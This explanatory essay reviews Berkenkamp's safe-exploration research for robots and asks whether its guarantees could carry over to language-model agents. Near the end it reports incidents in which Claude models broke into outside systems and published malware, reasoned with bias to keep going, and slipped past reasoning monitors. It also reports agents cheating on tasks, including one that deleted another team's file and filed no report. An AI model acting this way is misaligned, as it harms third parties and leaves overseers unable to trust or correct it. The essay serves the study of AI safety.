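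Koller and colleagues also explain why their method plans for reward and safety together and requires both plans to start with the same action. Simply replacing each unsafe action that an ordinary learning program proposes with the nearest safe one can leave the robot stuck. For example, a robot might be at position 0 on a line where the highest reward is at −1, which is forbidden, and the second highest is at +1. The program keeps proposing a step to −1, the nearest safe action is to stay put, and the robot never moves. With their method, the robot goes to +1.

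### Regions with a better shape

The certified region in the 2017 method is always a level set of *v*. If *v* is quadratic, its level sets are ellipses, which may fit badly into a true region of a different shape. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained a neural network to serve as *v*. The network's structure guarantees that its output is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, for any weights.

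Training begins with the largest level set that passes the safety test. The algorithm simulates the system from states just outside this set and records which ones end up inside. It adjusts the network so that the level set expands toward those states, then repeats the test. For a simulated pendulum, the final set covered most of the true safe region, more than either a quadratic function or a sixth-degree polynomial could certify. The polynomial did badly because the method used to compute it could not account for the motor's limited force.

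The set is not guaranteed to grow to fill the true region, and it may shrink during training. But every set must pass the test, so a failure in training only reduces how much of the true region is covered. The experiment used known dynamics. Richards and colleagues suggest combining the network with a Gaussian process, which would let a robot with an uncertain model explore a larger area.

### Beyond a single target

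Berkenkamp has also worked on systems with a finite number of states, where safety doesn't require a Lyapunov function. In 2016, he, Matteo Turchetta and Krause developed SafeMDP for a rover when the result of each move is known but the places that are too steep are not. The rover may go only to places that have been determined with high confidence to be safe and to have a safe way back. The three proved that the rover eventually explores everything it can safely reach, and tested the method on digital terrain models. Exploring everything is unnecessary if the rover only needs to reach one place. In 2019 they presented an add-on that takes suggestions from an ordinary, unsafe algorithm and investigates only the places that matter for deciding whether a suggestion is safe. It outperformed earlier methods in their experiments.

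Two other papers deal with uncertainty in the model but don't guarantee safety. The methods above assume that the robot can observe its full state, but in 2019 Silvan Melchior, Berkenkamp and others showed how to train Gaussian process models of unstable systems when part of the state is hidden. Earlier training methods failed on this combination. In 2023, Carlos Luis, Berkenkamp and others studied how uncertainty about the model makes predictions of total reward uncertain. Earlier methods gave only an upper bound on the resulting variance, while theirs converges to the variance itself and made exploration more efficient in their tests.

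Krause's group has continued the work on guarantees without Berkenkamp. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Manish Prajapat and colleagues (2025) replace the growing ellipsoids with simulations. They draw a finite number of possible systems from the Gaussian process, simulate each one, and prove how many they need for the results to cover the real system with high probability. Their controller always has a valid next plan, and they guarantee safety and stability with high probability.

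In *ActSafe* (2025), Yarden As and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays safe during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. A practical variant can learn from camera images, which methods that rely on a grid cannot handle. However, their definition of safety is weaker, because it only requires the expected total of a safety cost to stay within a budget. Koller and colleagues had already warned that a system can meet such constraints on average and still commit frequent or severe violations.

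## Which AI safety problem does this work address?

All of Berkenkamp's methods start from a safety condition specified in advance. In the introduction to his thesis, he names two main sources of unsafe behavior in reinforcement learning. One is an unknown environment, where the designer can define what is safe but nobody can tell in advance which actions will be. The other is a missing or wrong objective, which leads to undesirable, unfair or unethical behavior. A perfect model of the environment would solve the first problem, but a system with a bad objective would still misbehave. Berkenkamp chose to work on the unknown environment "since it is more tractable to analyze."

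### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asked for

Berkenkamp cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) for this distinction. The paper sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. If the robot's objective is wrong, it may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its vision so it finds no mess. If the objective is right but takes too much work to check often, the robot may throw away things people wanted to keep, since it can't ask about every item. If the objective is right but the robot knows too little, it may try a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing this last kind of accident.

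Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. They noted that engineers can often rely on a fixed rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They thought a program that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways for this approach, so they asked for more principled methods.

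Two suggestions from Amodei and colleagues closely match what Berkenkamp did. In bounded exploration, a system may act freely in a region where it can recover from even the worst action. With trusted policy oversight, it may try anything from which a trusted policy can recover, such as a dive that a helicopter can pull out of in time. They also suggested using expert demonstrations to create a baseline policy and limiting how far exploration departs from it. Berkenkamp's initial safe policy has a similar role, although it doesn't have to come from an expert.

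Other requests remain unmet. Amodei and colleagues wanted a broad set of test environments with many physical and abstract dangers, but Berkenkamp mostly used pendulums and quadrotors, where the danger is falling or crashing. They also asked how a system could tell which actions are risky enough to check with a human, and what it could safely do while waiting for an answer. Berkenkamp's confidence intervals suggest a partial answer, since a system could ask whenever an interval extends past the safety limit, but he didn't develop his methods that way.

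### The fellowship and his public statements

Open Philanthropy partly funded this research through its program on potential risks from advanced AI. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for 2018 lists Berkenkamp among seven researchers chosen from more than 180 applicants. The seven were to receive about $1.245 million in total over five years.

Open Philanthropy said it funded the fellows because AI might change civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, probably for the better but with significant risks. Besides academic excellence, it looked for fellows interested in making AI's long-term, large-scale impacts a central focus of their research. Its description of Berkenkamp's own work, however, mentions only robots that learn safely in the real world, within their physical limits and with theoretical guarantees. The fellows were free to decide which research was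 most valuable.

In his thesis, Berkenkamp thanks Open Philanthropy for the fellowship. His public talks cover only robots and other physical systems. *Safe model-based learning for robot control*, the slides for a talk by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2018), lists three requirements for safe learning: a way to define safety, a model whose error researchers can quantify, and an algorithm that collects data safely. Bosch's *Our People* page describes safety as "constraint satisfaction." Neither these sources nor his 2024 talk discusses alignment (whether an AI system pursues what people intend), advanced AI or governance, so they don't show his views on those subjects.

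In his 2024 talk, Berkenkamp does touch on wrong objectives, warning on one slide that it is "easy to encode unexpected behavior" in the rewards for ending a task. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it spends near its goal, for up to 100 steps, and 50 points for finishing. It can earn more by staying near the goal than by finishing. Berkenkamp recommends that the reward for a desired ending exceed the most the robot could earn otherwise, which here means more than 100 points. Likewise, the penalty for a crash should exceed the total penalty for the worst possible run without one, or the robot may crash early to avoid further penalties. If such problems persist, he suggests constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer sets limits separately from the reward but still has to choose the right ones.

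### Do the requirements hold for language-model agents?

Berkenkamp's safety guarantees require a measurable safety condition, a safe starting policy, calibrated uncertainty estimates and a way to return to safety. Each of these is hard to provide for a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to decide which commands to run or messages to send.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

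This looks like a case of an unknown environment, since the same actions would have harmed nobody in a simulation. Anthropic said something similar in July, then changed its assessment after looking more closely. In the most serious case, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise permitted the attack. Anthropic attributes the incidents to both recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing its task. Better information about the environment would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

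The biased reasoning is a failure of calibration. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. A Gaussian process can also be badly wrong, but a high reward beyond the safety limit does not change its confidence intervals, which depend on the kernel, the noise and the data. A language model does not separate judgment from reward in this way, because the same network judges the situation and pursues the task.

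A separate check helps only if the same error doesn't affect it. Anthropic found that monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A wrong kernel can similarly cause errors in SafeOpt's safety test. Anthropic's filters for dangerous autonomous actions did better and would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. These filters resemble Berkenkamp's rule that an action must pass a test before the robot takes it, but the evidence that they work comes from trials rather than a proof.

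An agent's safe starting policy could be to do nothing, like the car that stands still. But the agent has to be able to do nothing in practice. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. Progressing from doing nothing to doing something useful is also hard. SafeOpt can approve an untested controller setting because similar settings give similar results, but changing one character in a command can make it delete a different folder. To use SafeOpt here, researchers would need a kernel that correctly predicts which commands have similar effects.

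Engineers can often undo an agent's damage inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they can reset. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In Berkenkamp's terms, people had wrongly vouched for the safety of a region. Resetting a sandbox could not undo effects outside it, such as when Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

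The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, provides a case of a wrong objective. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

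Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent succeeded if judged by free space alone. A safe exploration algorithm would also have allowed the deletion if its only safety condition had been a minimum amount of free space, and more data about the storage would have increased its confidence that the deletion met that condition. An engineer could add a condition that protects other teams' files, but there may be too many kinds of damage to name each one in advance, as Amodei and colleagues argued with the vase.

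### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes giving AI systems in general the kind of guarantee that Berkenkamp sought for robots. The approach combines a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

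Berkenkamp's 2017 method has the same parts on a small scale. The Gaussian process is the world model, the requirement that the robot always be able to recover is the specification, and the grid test is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers already routinely write specifications for controllers that keep drones and robots in a safe region.

They also rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. If their assumptions hold, Berkenkamp's theorems reach level 9, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. His specifications are handwritten rules for a few properties, which is only level 3 of 7. Level 7 would cover everything people might want in any context. By this ranking, a general-purpose agent would need much better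 specifications than Berkenkamp's robots, but not a much stronger form of proof.

It would also need a far larger world model. A pendulum's model only has to predict the pendulum's motion. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the model would have to predict what happens when people follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can specify a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. Berkenkamp treats a robot's unknown motion similarly, by checking the whole confidence interval.

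The main argument for this work is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.01 percent at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps still gives at least about a 90 percent chance of safety. But someone has to justify the 0.01 percent, and engineers already struggle to justify the bounds SafeOpt needs for a few controller settings.

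Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan can succeed if the model is right about one course of events, while a guarantee has to cover all the relevant ones. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so engineers can monitor them. For self-driving cars, they propose monitors that trigger a backup system when an assumption fails. The backup has fewer rules to satisfy and assumes less about its surroundings. A similar check on the assumption of no internet access might have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

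Recent papers criticize each part of the proposal. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu argues that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the way a system carries out its decisions. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examines how two language models translated 303 reasoning problems into formal logic. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original. The sample of unfaithful translations was small, but the same problem applies to any safety specification that an AI system translates from ordinary language.

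*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every system that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. Some compliant systems are too complex to certify, meaning that even the shortest program that generates their description is too long. However, a developer needs a certificate for only one system and can look for a simpler design. The theorem becomes a serious obstacle if every useful system is too complex to certify.

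The idea still has support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area, though it acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version for formal checks. This is close to Berkenkamp's approach, in which learning and verification also happen together. The paper is a proposal for future research, and the guaranteed safe policy improvement it cites as evidence comes from model-based reinforcement learning rather than language models.
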